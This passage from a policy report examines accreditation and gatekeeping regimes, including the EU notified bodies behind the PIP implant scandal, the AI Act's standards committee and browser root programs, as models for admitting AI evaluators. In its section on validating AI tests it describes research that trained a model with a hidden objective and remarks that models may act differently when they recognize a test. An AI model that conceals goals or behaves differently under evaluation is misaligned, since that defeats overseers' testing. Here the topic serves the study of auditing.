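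The merged body is now operating, but the merger was still incomplete in mid-2026. DAkkS (2026) reported that Germany sent a letter of intent in December 2025 but attended the April 2026 meetings only as an observer. The members were to vote on a revised constitution on June 18, and the German economy ministry will decide whether Germany joins once the European conditions are met. European Accreditation's account of the revised text, issued at the end of July, covers national law and market competition but does not mention voting rights for accredited organizations or the result of the vote. Certifiers can carry on as before, and in *Global Accreditation Cooperation*, ANAB expects the old associations' marks to remain usable until at least January 2029.

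### One national body or several competitors

Each EU country has a single national accreditation body, which must not make a profit or compete with its counterparts. A laboratory or certifier normally has to apply to the body in its own country. In 2021 the European Court of Justice enforced this rule in a case about Analisi G. Caracciolo, an Italian laboratory accredited by an American company, Perry Johnson Laboratory Accreditation. The court held that accreditation from outside the EU could not replace that of the Italian national body, even if the foreign body met international standards. Britain has kept the same design, with UKAS as its only national body.

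This mostly prevents applicants from shopping for a lenient accreditor. But anyone who gains influence over the national body can influence every admission in the country, and an applicant it wrongly refuses has nowhere else to apply. In Ireland, a government department appoints the national body, which is part of the Health and Safety Authority, a state agency (INAB (2025)). Nothing suggests that an Irish minister has interfered in an accreditation, but one might do so through the existing budget and reporting lines. Peer evaluation gives some protection, because a country's exporters could lose their recognition abroad if its government interfered with the national body too openly.

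In the United States, several accreditation bodies compete, including ANAB, A2LA, the International Accreditation Service and Perry Johnson. An applicant that finds one too strict can apply to another. Defense contracting is an exception, because a single body accredits its cybersecurity assessors.

No study has measured whether competition makes accreditation bodies less rigorous, but there is good evidence about inspectors, who work one level below them. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and drivers were less likely to return to a garage that had failed them. Certifiers choosing an accreditation body are in much the same position as those drivers, except that they know more about which bodies are strict.

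Banking offers a closer parallel, because state and federal supervisors take turns examining the same state-chartered banks. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) found that federal supervisors downgraded banks nearly twice as often as state supervisors did, using the same rating scale. They attributed this mainly to state supervisors' concern for the local economy and found no support for the idea that supervisors wanted jobs in banks. Two bodies can therefore apply one standard very differently without anyone being corrupt, which gives an applicant who can choose between them a reason to pick the more lenient one.

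Peer evaluation against ISO/IEC 17011 should narrow these differences. Competition among accreditation bodies also helps where political pressure is the greater worry. If a president pressured one body to drop an unwelcome AI evaluator, the evaluator could go to another. A state that accepts private accreditation, as California's agency might, could keep that benefit and still discourage shopping for a lenient accreditor by requiring applicants to disclose every refusal, suspension and withdrawal by any accreditation body.

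### The forensic laboratory in Washington

ANAB had accredited the District of Columbia's forensic laboratory under ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing and calibration laboratories. The laboratory linked cartridge cases from two killings in 2015 to a single gun. Prosecutors had outside examiners re-examine the evidence, and the examiners concluded that the cartridge cases came from different guns. In March 2021, a team of experts working for the prosecutors reported that the laboratory's managers had concealed conflicting conclusions.

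ANAB suspended the laboratory on April 2, 2021 and withdrew its accreditation soon afterwards, citing credible evidence that it had deliberately hidden information from ANAB's assessors. The director resigned, the city sent forensic work to outside laboratories, and some units regained accreditation only at the end of 2023.

ANAB acted quickly against a prominent government client once it had the experts' report, which suggests it was not protecting its fees. But its assessors, who depended on the laboratory for information, had earlier failed to find the problem. It took prosecutors with their own access to the cartridge cases to expose it. Few outsiders have comparable access to an unreleased AI model.

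### Can AI tests meet the laboratory standard?

ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to validate any method it develops, which means showing that the method works for its intended use. The laboratory must also evaluate the uncertainty of its measurements and compare its results with those of other laboratories where it can.

A chemist can validate a test for lead by adding a known amount to clean water and checking whether the test detects it. There is no natural supply of AI models with a known tendency to deceive, but researchers can make something similar. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. A method that catches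 a planted objective may still miss one that arose by accident, and a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

Requiring validated methods fits AI testing well in principle, but at present it would exclude much of what evaluators do. Kalkar and colleagues stress that running a method correctly doesn't show that the method can support the evaluator's conclusion. They propose introducing requirements in stages and, in the meantime, having evaluators disclose when no reliable method exists for a question. They also suggest mixing simulated cases into evaluators' routine work, so that an admitting body could measure their skill without them knowing which cases are tests.

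Two features of the existing system would help. ISO/IEC 17011 allows a "flexible scope", which lets an accredited organization change its methods within an area where the accreditation body has confirmed its competence. An AI evaluator could replace an outdated test without a new application, although it would also have more freedom to choose tests its clients liked. European Accreditation also published guidelines in 2026 on small comparisons between laboratories, which suit a field with few testers. The joint exercises of the AI institutes could serve a similar purpose.

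The contract terms in ISO/IEC 17011 may be even more useful. An accredited organization must, where applicable, have enforceable agreements that require its clients to let the accreditation body's assessors watch it work on their premises. If an evaluator working on site at OpenAI or Anthropic were accredited on those terms, the developer would have to admit the accreditation body's assessors too. That access is for assessing the evaluator's performance, and it may not extend to material the developer has redacted.

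### The British plan for AI assurance

Britain intends to start with professional certification or registration of the individuals who carry out outside audits, tests and similar checks of AI systems. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in September 2025, also considers accrediting the firms that do this work, but treats that as a less promising first step because the technical standards that firms would have to meet are still immature.

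The department planned to convene a consortium to draft a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of the skills that AI assurers need, and guidance on what information companies should give them. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. None of this creates an admitting body yet, but the skills framework could lead to a certificate for individuals. UKAS could accredit whoever issued the certificates under ISO/IEC 17024, the existing standard for certifying people.

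Certifying individuals would fill a gap left by ISO/IEC 42001, since it could test whether someone can examine a model. It would also move the risk of capture to the drafting of the skills framework, an early and rather obscure stage.

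## European notified bodies and the committees that write their standards

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel it had declared. It could sell them across Europe because TÜV Rheinland, a German testing firm, had examined the declared design and certified the company's quality system. TÜV Rheinland was acting as a notified body, an organization that an EU member state has authorized to assess products against EU law. The scandal led the EU to change how member states authorize notified bodies, and the EU's AI Act now applies much of the same system to AI.

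### What TÜV Rheinland did and did not check

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit, and PIP's staff hid the undeclared gel before the auditors arrived. The auditors never went through PIP's business records or ordered a test of the implants. The fraud came to light only after French inspectors visited the factory in March 2010.

Estimates of the number of women who received PIP implants range from 300,000 to 400,000 worldwide, including about 30,000 in France. Medical Xpress (2013) reported that more than 16,000 women had their implants removed by November 2013, although health officials in various countries did not consider the implants toxic or think they increased the risk of breast cancer.

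PIP went bankrupt, so women and distributors sued TÜV Rheinland. They complained that it had never checked the implants, even though it could have inspected the factory without warning or tested samples. TÜV Rheinland answered that checking implants was not its job. Courts issued conflicting rulings for years.

| Court | Decision about TÜV Rheinland |
|---|---|
| French criminal courts, 2013–2018 | It was a victim of PIP's fraud |
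| Toulon commercial court, 2013 | It owed damages, because a thorough inspection would have found the fraud |
| Aix-en-Provence appeal court, 2015 | It had no duty to take samples or test implants on the market |
| EU Court of Justice, 2017 | Notified bodies have no general duty to inspect without notice, but must act on evidence of a fault |
| French Supreme Court, 2018 | The Aix ruling could not stand, and the case went to Paris |
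| Versailles appeal court, January 2021 | It did not breach its duty of care |
| Paris appeal court, May 2021 | It was negligent |
| German courts, by 2023 | More than 240 decisions dismissed claims against it |

TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* describes a "particularly sophisticated fraud" that deceived both the firm and health authorities. Claimants argued that an auditor could have caught it easily, because PIP had bought far too little of the declared gel to fill the implants it sold. *French PIP/TÜV decision*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, warns notified bodies that a manufacturer's fraud might not excuse them if a proper inspection would have exposed it.

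The rulings conflict partly because EU law gave notified bodies powers but did not require them to use those powers. Under the old directive, manufacturers had to let them carry out inspections, including unannounced ones, according to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019). Yet the EU court found no general duty to make unannounced inspections or examine devices, Mezher (2017) reported in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies*. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EU Court Ruling raises questions regarding Notified Body liability* (2017), notified bodies could still be liable to patients, but national law set the conditions. A French patient could therefore win even if a German patient lost.

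For the German authority that had admitted TÜV Rheinland, this meant a notified body could miss a fraud lasting years and arguably still satisfy the rules. The case is good evidence that the criteria were weak, but not that TÜV Rheinland or PIP had captured the authority. TÜV Rheinland later qualified under much stricter rules.

### Joint assessments and the shortage that followed

A notified body's certificate is valid throughout the EU, so a manufacturer can hire a body in another member state, as PIP did. Each country's authority used to approve and supervise its notified bodies on its own, and some authorities were stricter than others. A lenient authority helped its country's notified bodies win customers, while most of the patients at risk might live abroad. In 2012, reporters from the medical journal BMJ and the Daily Telegraph invented a hip implant with the same dangerous features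 as a recalled one, and found notified bodies willing to help it towards approval.

The EU introduced joint assessments in 2013 and strengthened them in its 2017 Medical Device Regulation. A team of three experts, one from the European Commission and two from other member states, now examines each applicant alongside the national authority. They read its documents, visit its offices and check how it corrects any faults. The national authority still decides, but it must consider the team's opinion and a recommendation from a group representing all member states. Other governments and the Commission can then object.

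The regulation also turned some of TÜV Rheinland's unused powers into duties. A notified body must make an unannounced visit to each manufacturer at least once every five years and test samples of its devices. Manufacturers must disclose any earlier application that they withdrew or another body refused, which makes it harder to shop for a lenient body.

Europe had roughly 80 notified bodies for medical devices in 2012. When the regulation began to apply in May 2021, about 20 had qualified under it, and by January 2023 only 36 had. Manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications for new certificates by October 2022, and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. More than 17,000 old certificates were due to expire in the first five months of 2024. The EU therefore extended the deadline to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk, for manufacturers that met certain conditions.

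The number of bodies fell from 80 to 20 partly because some merged, left the market or were still waiting for a decision, and because British bodies lost their status when Britain left the EU. The regulation also gave each remaining body more work, so stricter admission was not the only cause of the shortage. Nobody can therefore say how many incompetent bodies the joint assessments kept out.

The EU postponed its deadlines without lowering the entry criteria, so the shortage did not undo the reform. But the delay kept certificates from the old system valid for longer, including some from bodies that had never qualified under the new criteria. A legislature that tightens admission after a scandal needs to give good applicants time to qualify, or it will have to keep relying on the bodies it no longer trusts.

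### What the AI Act keeps and what it changes

Under the AI Act, each member state names at least one notifying authority to admit and supervise notified bodies, and may let its national accreditation body examine applicants. The authority must avoid conflicts of interest with the bodies it admits. Like an accreditation body under ISO/IEC 17011, it may not sell consultancy, do the work of notified bodies, or let the people who assessed an applicant decide on its application. It also needs enough staff who understand AI, information technology and law, including fundamental rights. The Act requires the authority to act independently and impartially, but leaves each government to decide how to fund the authority and appoint its leaders.

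Applicants must meet requirements on "independence, competence, absence of conflicts of interests" and cybersecurity (*Recital 126* of the Act). A notified body must be independent of the developer it assesses, that developer's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It may not help design or market the systems it assesses, or offer consultancy that would compromise its judgment. It must also keep enough expertise in-house to judge its subcontractors' work.

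These rules go further than California's, but developers may still choose any suitable notified body in the EU, and they pay it for the work. The Act doesn't limit how much of a body's income may come from one developer.

The largest change from the medical device rules is that the AI Act has no joint assessment of its own. Other governments and the Commission can object to a notification within two weeks if the applicant is accredited, or within two months if not, but they have to judge from documents that the home country supplies. A government that wants to help a national firm would therefore find it easier to get an AI body accepted than a medical device body.

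The EU's July 2026 amendments (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*) may narrow this gap for some applicants. A body seeking admission under both the AI Act and another product law can file one application and undergo a unified assessment where the other law provides for one. A body that works on medical devices could then face assessors from other countries, while a newcomer that tests only face recognition would not.

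The Commission can also act after a body has joined the list. If it has reason to doubt a body's competence, it must investigate, and the national authority must supply the information it asks for. If the body no longer meets the requirements, the Commission asks the member state to correct the problem, if necessary by suspending or withdrawing the body's status. If the member state fails to act, the Commission can suspend, restrict or withdraw the status itself. This is a useful defense against a government that protects its own notified body, but the Commission first has to learn that something is wrong. In PIP's case, French inspectors exposed the fraud, rather than the notified body's German supervisor.

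### Which AI systems need a notified body

Most high-risk AI systems will never go to a notified body.

| AI system | Who assesses it before sale | When the main duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The developer, if it fully applies official EU standards; otherwise usually a notified body | December 2, 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | The developer | December 2, 2027 |
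| Safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under its own law, sometimes a notified body | August 2, 2028 |

A public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place for biometric systems used by police, immigration or asylum authorities. The July 2026 regulation also makes the Commission responsible for any required outside assessment of systems that its AI Office supervises, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Private notified bodies will therefore assess few systems from the companies that dominate the debate about AI testing elsewhere.

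The amendments moved machinery from the Act's main regime to machinery law. They also clarify that adding AI to a product does not automatically require a third-party check. Where product law lets manufacturers rely on standards and assess their own products, they can continue to do so.

The amendments postponed both dates in the table because the standards and the national authorities were late. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* reported that, a week before the August 2025 deadline for naming authorities, several countries had still not formally named theirs. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported that some countries were late in appointing the authorities that would admit bodies for medical AI. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of notified bodies and the work each may do, so the public can at least see which countries admit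 the most.

Notified bodies that already work under other product laws may, under certain conditions, assess high-risk AI in those products for 18 months from July 27, 2026. This temporary permission ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for such products begin. A body that wants to work under the permanent rules must therefore apply well before most of its customers have to comply. If many apply late, notifying authorities will face the same pressure as in medical devices to choose between a shortage of notified bodies and hasty approvals.

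### A separate route for general-purpose models

Notified bodies have no role in assessing general-purpose models as such, including the models behind popular chatbots. The Commission's AI Office supervises these models directly. It can evaluate a model that may pose a systemic risk, or one whose developer's documents do not settle whether the model complies with the Act. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can demand access to the model, including its source code.

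This removes the developer's choice of evaluator, which was the main weakness of the arrangements in Illinois. But the Commission both picks the evaluators and decides what to do with their findings. If it wanted to avoid a dispute with a powerful company or a foreign government, it could appoint cautious experts or none.

The Commission can draw these experts from a scientific panel of 60 people that it named in June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel also advises on how to classify and evaluate models, and it can send the AI Office a formal alert about a systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, members serve renewable two-year terms, and at least 80 percent must come from the EU or its partners in the European Free Trade Association and European Economic Area. Each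 of those countries has one to three members.

Panel members must have expertise in AI and be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They may not take instructions from anyone and must publish a declaration of their interests. Experts whom the Commission appoints from outside the panel must meet the same standards of expertise and independence. These standards are hard to meet in so small a field. The AI Office has to manage any conflicts, so the experts' independence depends largely on how strictly the office treats past employment and current research ties.

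The national quotas prevent one country from filling the panel, but they do not limit how many members can come from one institution. Five of the 60 members belong or used to belong to one research center at the University of Cambridge. The center studies AI evaluation among other things, so it is a natural place to look for experts, and five people cannot outvote the rest. A larger group from one institution would raise the worry about a shared outlook that Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva described for American evaluators.

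Renewal after two years gives the Commission some influence over members who want to stay. Public funding at least keeps developers from exerting similar influence through fees. Industry is represented on a separate Advisory Forum, whose 174 members also include academics and civil society, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). This separation lets companies give advice without evaluating their own models or those of their rivals.

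### How the standards committee works

The AI Act leaves much of its technical detail to standards. For example, it requires developers of high-risk systems to reduce risks to an acceptable level, and the standards will describe how to manage those risks. Companies that follow an officially approved standard get a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities presume they comply with the legal requirements the standard covers.

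A body that meets an approved standard for its own work is similarly presumed to qualify as a notified body. Once standards for biometric systems exist, developers that follow them fully can assess their own systems. The people who write standards can therefore influence both how hard it is to become a notified body and how much work notified bodies get.

CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organizations, set up a committee called JTC 21 to write the AI standards. Experts in five working groups draft the texts and try to reach consensus. Each draft then goes to a public enquiry. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that people from any member country can comment at this stage, even if they do not belong to its national standards body. After the working group has dealt with the comments, the national standards bodies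 hold a formal vote, in which larger countries carry more weight.

Each national body settles its position in a "mirror committee" of its own members. A company with offices in several countries can join several mirror committees. Consumer groups, trade unions, environmental groups and small businesses have EU-funded representatives at JTC 21, but these representatives cannot vote.

The Commission checks whether a finished standard meets the Act's requirements, and the presumption of conformity applies only after the Commission lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Member states and the European Parliament can still object.

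### Counting the committee's members

For *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to find out who sits on JTC 21. It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, then added others found through posts, conference pages and similar sources. Of the 143 people it identified, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, which together made up 55 percent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

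Nearly a quarter of the corporate representatives worked for American companies, and Microsoft and IBM had four each. DEKRA, a German testing and certification company that is already a notified body for medical devices, had two. Firms like DEKRA know how conformity assessment works, but they could also benefit from criteria that suit established bodies.

The count relies on what people put online, and the researchers could not confirm every membership. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of registered experts at more than 200, so the count missed at least a quarter of them. The count may also overstate the share of consultants, who sell their expertise and so have a good commercial reason to mention the committee on LinkedIn. Corporate Europe Observatory, however, saw no reason to expect one group to advertise its membership more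 than another.

JTC 21's secretariat did not answer the group's request for a list of participants. The Commission replied and acknowledged that most participants came from industry. It called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards and pointed out that more civil society experts had joined than for other safety laws.

The European Commission described the committee's makeup differently a year later, in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It cited a survey, launched by a JTC 21 task group in March 2025, which found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The results are on an internal platform, so outsiders cannot check how many people responded.

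Both counts could be roughly right. New members may have joined between the two counts, and some of the consultants in the first may have described themselves as independents in the second. The distinction matters because a consultant may be working for a large technology company. Consultants do not have to disclose their clients publicly, and the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no official statistics on the experts' employers.

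### How much influence industry has

Only national bodies vote, so a majority of seats in the working groups does not give industry a majority of votes. But industry is also well represented in the national bodies. Kroet (2025) reported in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* that corporate representatives made up 56 percent of the French mirror committee, 50 percent of the British one and 58 percent of the Dutch one.

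Corporate Europe Observatory found that Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. Delegation leaders must present the position their national committee has agreed, but they can influence the discussions that produce it. An anonymous expert told the Observatory about hearing people from seven countries express similar opinions and later realizing that they all had the same manager. If this account is accurate, apparent agreement among countries may reflect the views of a single company.

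The number of participants also matters less than their time and money. An officer of one national committee estimated that about twenty people followed the work closely and at most five wrote the text. Large companies can pay employees to work on standards full-time and offer their internal policies as a first draft. The EU gives ETUC an average of €366,000 a year for its standards work in all fields, not only AI.

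Civil society and small businesses hold some important positions. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, chairs the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness. Non-industry experts told Corporate Europe Observatory that they had improved protections for fundamental rights in the drafts.

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 is the best evidence of what happens when industry pushes for a weaker standard. According to an expert on the committee, large American technology companies wanted Europe to use this international standard for the quality management that the AI Act requires. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard and was also the editor for the corresponding work at JTC 21. Critics objected that the standard deals with risks to an organization, not the risks to people's health, safety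 and rights that the Act covers. The same expert said the international definition of risk would have let companies weigh those rights against profit.

The Commission agreed with the critics and ruled the standard unsuitable for this purpose. Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would therefore not give the company a presumption of conformity with the Act's quality management rules. Resistance from committee members and the Commission's review prevented what could have become a clear case of capture through control of the criteria. The argument still delayed work on quality management by more than a year.

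Some of the group's interviewees suspected that large companies delayed JTC 21 deliberately because they preferred to write standards at the international level, where civil society is weaker. The delay benefited developers by helping to persuade the EU to postpone the duties for biometric and other listed uses by 16 months. That benefit does not establish that industry caused the delay on purpose. Standards often take years, and this committee had to turn fundamental rights into technical requirements, which European standards bodies had not done before.

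### Secrecy and the Ombudsman's decision

CEN and CENELEC do not publish JTC 21's minutes or membership list. Their code of conduct forbids participants to identify other participants or their employers when using information from meetings outside the official minutes. In their reply to the Ombudsman, CEN and CENELEC emphasized the public enquiry and formal vote, and said they had informed the public about the AI work more than usual through a website and newsletter.

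Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and the committee's working documents, make consultants disclose their clients, and apply rules like those for its own expert groups. The Commission replied that members of its expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Applying that rule to JTC 21 would exclude AI developers and their technical knowledge.

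The Commission is right about exclusion, but publishing a list of experts' employers and clients would not exclude anyone. Microsoft's experts could keep contributing, and national bodies could see when several supporters of a proposal work for the same company. The Commission also argued that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which earn money from standards. That is a much stronger reason to protect draft texts than to conceal who wrote them.

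The European Ombudsman closed the case on November 25, 2026, without finding maladministration. In the decision, summarized in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it meaningfully reviews the content of standards before approving them. But the Ombudsman encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency and made other suggestions. The Commission does not have to follow them, and it maintains that it is up to CEN and CENELEC to set their own internal rules.

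## Web browsers, certificate authorities and their auditors

Web security admits and expels organizations far more openly than JTC 21 writes standards. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser has to confirm that the site belongs to the bank. The site presents a certificate, a small file that ties its address to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority, usually a private company, issues the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the address. The browser accepts the certificate if it traces back to an authority on a list that comes with the browser or operating system. Otherwise it warns the visitor.

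Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, keep the most important lists of trusted authorities. Each list is called a "root store", and the rules and staff behind it form a root program. An authority on one of these lists can vouch for any website in the world. According to *Operation Black Tulip*, by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, browsers trusted about 600 authorities in 2011, and an attacker needed to break into only one of them. ENISA added that websites had little reason to choose a more secure authority.

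### Who may audit a certificate authority

A certificate authority must pass regular audits to join a browser's list of trusted authorities and stay on it. Browser makers therefore decide both which authorities to trust and which auditors' reports to accept. The authorities correspond to AI developers, and their auditors to AI evaluators.

The CA/Browser Forum, an association of certificate authorities and browser makers, sets the common rules. Its *Audit Criteria* requires qualified auditors to follow an eligible scheme, such as WebTrust, which comes from the accounting profession, or the standards of ETSI, a European standards organization. A government's own audit scheme may also qualify if the browser maker confirms it. Mozilla takes its definition of a qualified auditor from the Forum's rules.

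Certificate authorities thus help define who may audit them, which would worry anyone concerned about who controls the criteria. The main protection is that a browser maker can set stricter requirements than the Forum. In *CA/Auditor Compliance*, Mozilla reserves the right to refuse audits from an otherwise qualified firm or from one of its offices.

In *Policy 2.8*, Ben Wilson (2021) suggested that Mozilla tighten its entry rule by requiring ETSI auditors to join a council of accredited audit bodies. The council had made their reports more consistent. Membership was free, so the rule would have cost newcomers little, but it would still have given existing auditors some influence over who could join them.

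### DigiNotar's clean audits

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that served notaries, government departments and ordinary websites. In November 2010 PricewaterhouseCoopers (2010) certified that its system for issuing certificates met two ETSI standards. The approval ran for three years, subject to yearly checks. Verheul (2008) had explained to DigiNotar in *Register of TTP.NL certificates* that the Dutch accreditation body, RvA, supervised the firms that did these audits. RvA itself underwent peer evaluation.

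An intruder broke into DigiNotar's outer network on June 17, 2011 and forged a first certificate on July 10, according to *Black Tulip*, the final report of the security firm Fox-IT (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012). DigiNotar noticed on July 19, revoked the forgeries it could find and hired a different security firm, but did not tell the browser makers or its regulator. A report on July 27 identified two certificate servers that the intruder had reached (Frantzen, 2011, *DigiNotar looses their accreditation for qualified certificates*), but Fox-IT later found that the intruder had compromised all eight.

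The breach, which DigiNotar had kept secret, became public in late August after a Gmail user in Iran posted about a browser warning. Someone had been using a forged certificate for Google's addresses to intercept traffic. DigiNotar's server had received requests to check that certificate's validity from about 300,000 internet addresses, 95 percent of them in Iran. Fox-IT identified 531 forged certificates but could not compile a complete list, because DigiNotar kept its logs on the breached servers and someone had tampered with them.

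Mozilla removed DigiNotar within days. Its *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gave three reasons: DigiNotar had said nothing about the forged certificates for six weeks, nobody knew how many there were, and attackers were already using them.

The Dutch government asked Mozilla to exempt the certificates that DigiNotar issued for government services, which the government's computer emergency team believed were safe. Mozilla agreed, but withdrew the exemption later that week after the government examined DigiNotar and changed its mind. Mozilla had accepted the first assessment from a party with a strong interest in keeping the certificates trusted, since Dutch tax filing depended on DigiNotar and an abrupt removal could have held up payments to the state. Nothing suggests that officials knew their assessment was wrong.

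The Dutch telecommunications regulator, OPTA, took about two weeks longer than Mozilla to act. It supervised DigiNotar's qualified certificates, which are used for legally binding electronic signatures, but had no responsibility for the certificates that protected websites. OPTA ended DigiNotar's registration on September 14. Notaries and bailiffs went to court to keep their certificates until they had replacements, but lost.

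DigiNotar's bankruptcy trustee then used the clean audits as a defense. The company had put all its certificate servers in a single Windows domain, so one weak password opened every server. The trustee pointed out that no auditor had objected. OPTA, the regulator, replied in *Beslissing op bezwaar beeindiging registratie Diginotar* (2012) that an auditor's silence about a security measure does not prove the measure meets the standard.

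ENISA noted that DigiNotar had passed an audit every year despite lacking antivirus protection and adequate logs. The audits mainly checked management systems, as TÜV Rheinland's did at PIP. The Dutch Safety Board later criticized OPTA and the agency in charge of government certificates for relying on audits that DigiNotar itself had ordered. These findings suggest weak criteria and passive supervision, but they do not show that DigiNotar had captured its auditors or the agencies.

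### WoSign, StartCom and the auditor Mozilla refused

Five years later Mozilla acted against WoSign, a Chinese authority, and this time it also punished the auditor. The industry had banned new certificates signed with SHA-1, an aging algorithm, from January 1, 2016. Browsers enforced the ban by checking the start date in each certificate. But the issuing authority writes that date, so it could evade the ban by backdating certificates.

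Mozilla's public investigation report, *WoSign and StartCom*, describes 62 suspicious certificates, all dated Sunday, December 20, 2015. WoSign's staff normally issued certificates of this type during working hours, and the records showed a lunch break, but the times on these 62 were spread across 24 hours. Six also carried timestamps from a public log that were 10 to 28 days later than WoSign's dates. In almost 900 other WoSign certificates with such timestamps, the gap never exceeded 51 hours.

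Mozilla also found that WoSign had bought StartCom, an Israeli authority, in November 2015 and concealed the purchase. It concluded that StartCom had then backdated certificates for Tyro, an Australian payments company that had probably failed to replace SHA-1 in time. Another payments company, Worldpay, had the same problem and asked for an exception. Browser makers argued about the request in public and reluctantly let Symantec issue the certificates. Both companies got the certificates they needed, but outsiders could object to Worldpay's exception before browser makers granted it.

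The Hong Kong office of Ernst & Young (EY) audited WoSign. Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* lists problems the office missed. Most or all of WoSign's certificates had missing or incorrect policy identifiers, and one server appeared to run software almost five years old. WoSign argued that another flaw, which let applicants add web addresses they did not control, was "too technical" for most auditors to find. If so, the audits gave browser makers little assurance that WoSign's certificates were genuine. Mozilla also partly blamed WoSign, because an authority is supposed to tell its auditor about known faults.

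Browser makers had been slow too. Google had raised the faulty identifiers with WoSign in April 2015 and believed that a competent auditor should have caught many of the problems. Mozilla learned about them only sixteen months later, in August 2016, and kept accepting the office's audits in the meantime.

On October 13, 2016, Kathleen Wilson posted Mozilla's draft decision, *Remediation Plan for WoSign and StartCom*, on a public mailing list. Readers noticed that it gave two different cut-off dates and argued over the conditions for readmission. WoSign had earlier proposed limiting itself to the Chinese market, but Mozilla did not accept that Chinese users deserved a less trustworthy authority.

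In *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016), Mozilla announced its final decision to reject certificates dated after October 21. Older ones kept working for a time, to spare websites that had done nothing wrong. Mozilla completed the removal of the two authorities with Firefox 58 in January 2018. Google (2016) also removed them in stages.

Mozilla's ban on EY's Hong Kong office is permanent and covers the office's work anywhere in the world, but not other EY offices. The office is the only entry on Mozilla's public list of refused auditors. PricewaterhouseCoopers, which approved DigiNotar, is not listed. Banning all of EY would have harmed certificate authorities that other EY offices had audited carefully. Banning one office is fairer, but it probably does little to deter a global firm.

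### Removing a large authority

In March 2011, Comodo, which had roughly a quarter of the market, suffered an attack like DigiNotar's, but browsers continued to trust it. Mozilla said this was because Comodo had contained the problem and reported it immediately. ENISA suggested another reason, that authorities of this size might be "too large to fail".

Google estimated that in early 2015 Symantec's certificates made up more than 30 percent of all valid certificates on the web. In January 2017 an outside researcher searched the public logs and found certificates that Symantec's systems should never have issued. They came through partner companies that Symantec had allowed to approve certificates and had supervised poorly. Google said that at least 30,000 certificates were in doubt. Symantec put the number at 127 and called Google's claims exaggerated.

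Google proposed sanctions in March 2017 and, after months of public argument, settled on a timetable in September:

1. By December 1, 2017, another authority had to take over the issuing of Symantec's new certificates.
2. In April 2018, Chrome stopped accepting Symantec certificates issued before June 2016.
3. In October 2018, Chrome stopped accepting everything else from Symantec's old systems.

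Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, for about $950 million and a stake in DigiCert. Mozilla followed a similar timetable but postponed its last step, because more than 1 percent of the million most popular websites still used affected certificates.

In June 2024 Google announced that it would remove Entrust, another long-established authority, citing six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Chrome would reject Entrust certificates first logged publicly after November 11, 2024. By using the log's timestamp, Google closed the loophole that WoSign had exploited.

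| Authority | Main fault | Notice before the browser refused new certificates | What happened to existing certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 (Firefox) | Concealed a break-in | None | Refused within days |
| WoSign and StartCom, 2016 (Firefox) | Backdating and a concealed purchase | Eight days from the draft decision | Most accepted until January 2018 |
| Symantec, 2017 (Chrome) | Poor control of partners | Almost three months from the final plan | Accepted until April or October 2018 |
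| Entrust, 2024 (Chrome) | Repeated failure to correct faults | Four and a half months | Accepted until they expired |

The two largest authorities got the most time, but they had also done the least urgent harm, since nobody had shown that attackers were using their certificates to spy on people. Four cases are too few to tell whether size or urgency explains the extra time. They do show that a browser maker can remove a very large authority if it gives websites time to move. A website can switch to another authority in an afternoon, so removing an authority is much easier than replacing a notified body with a two-year queue.

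### What made removal possible

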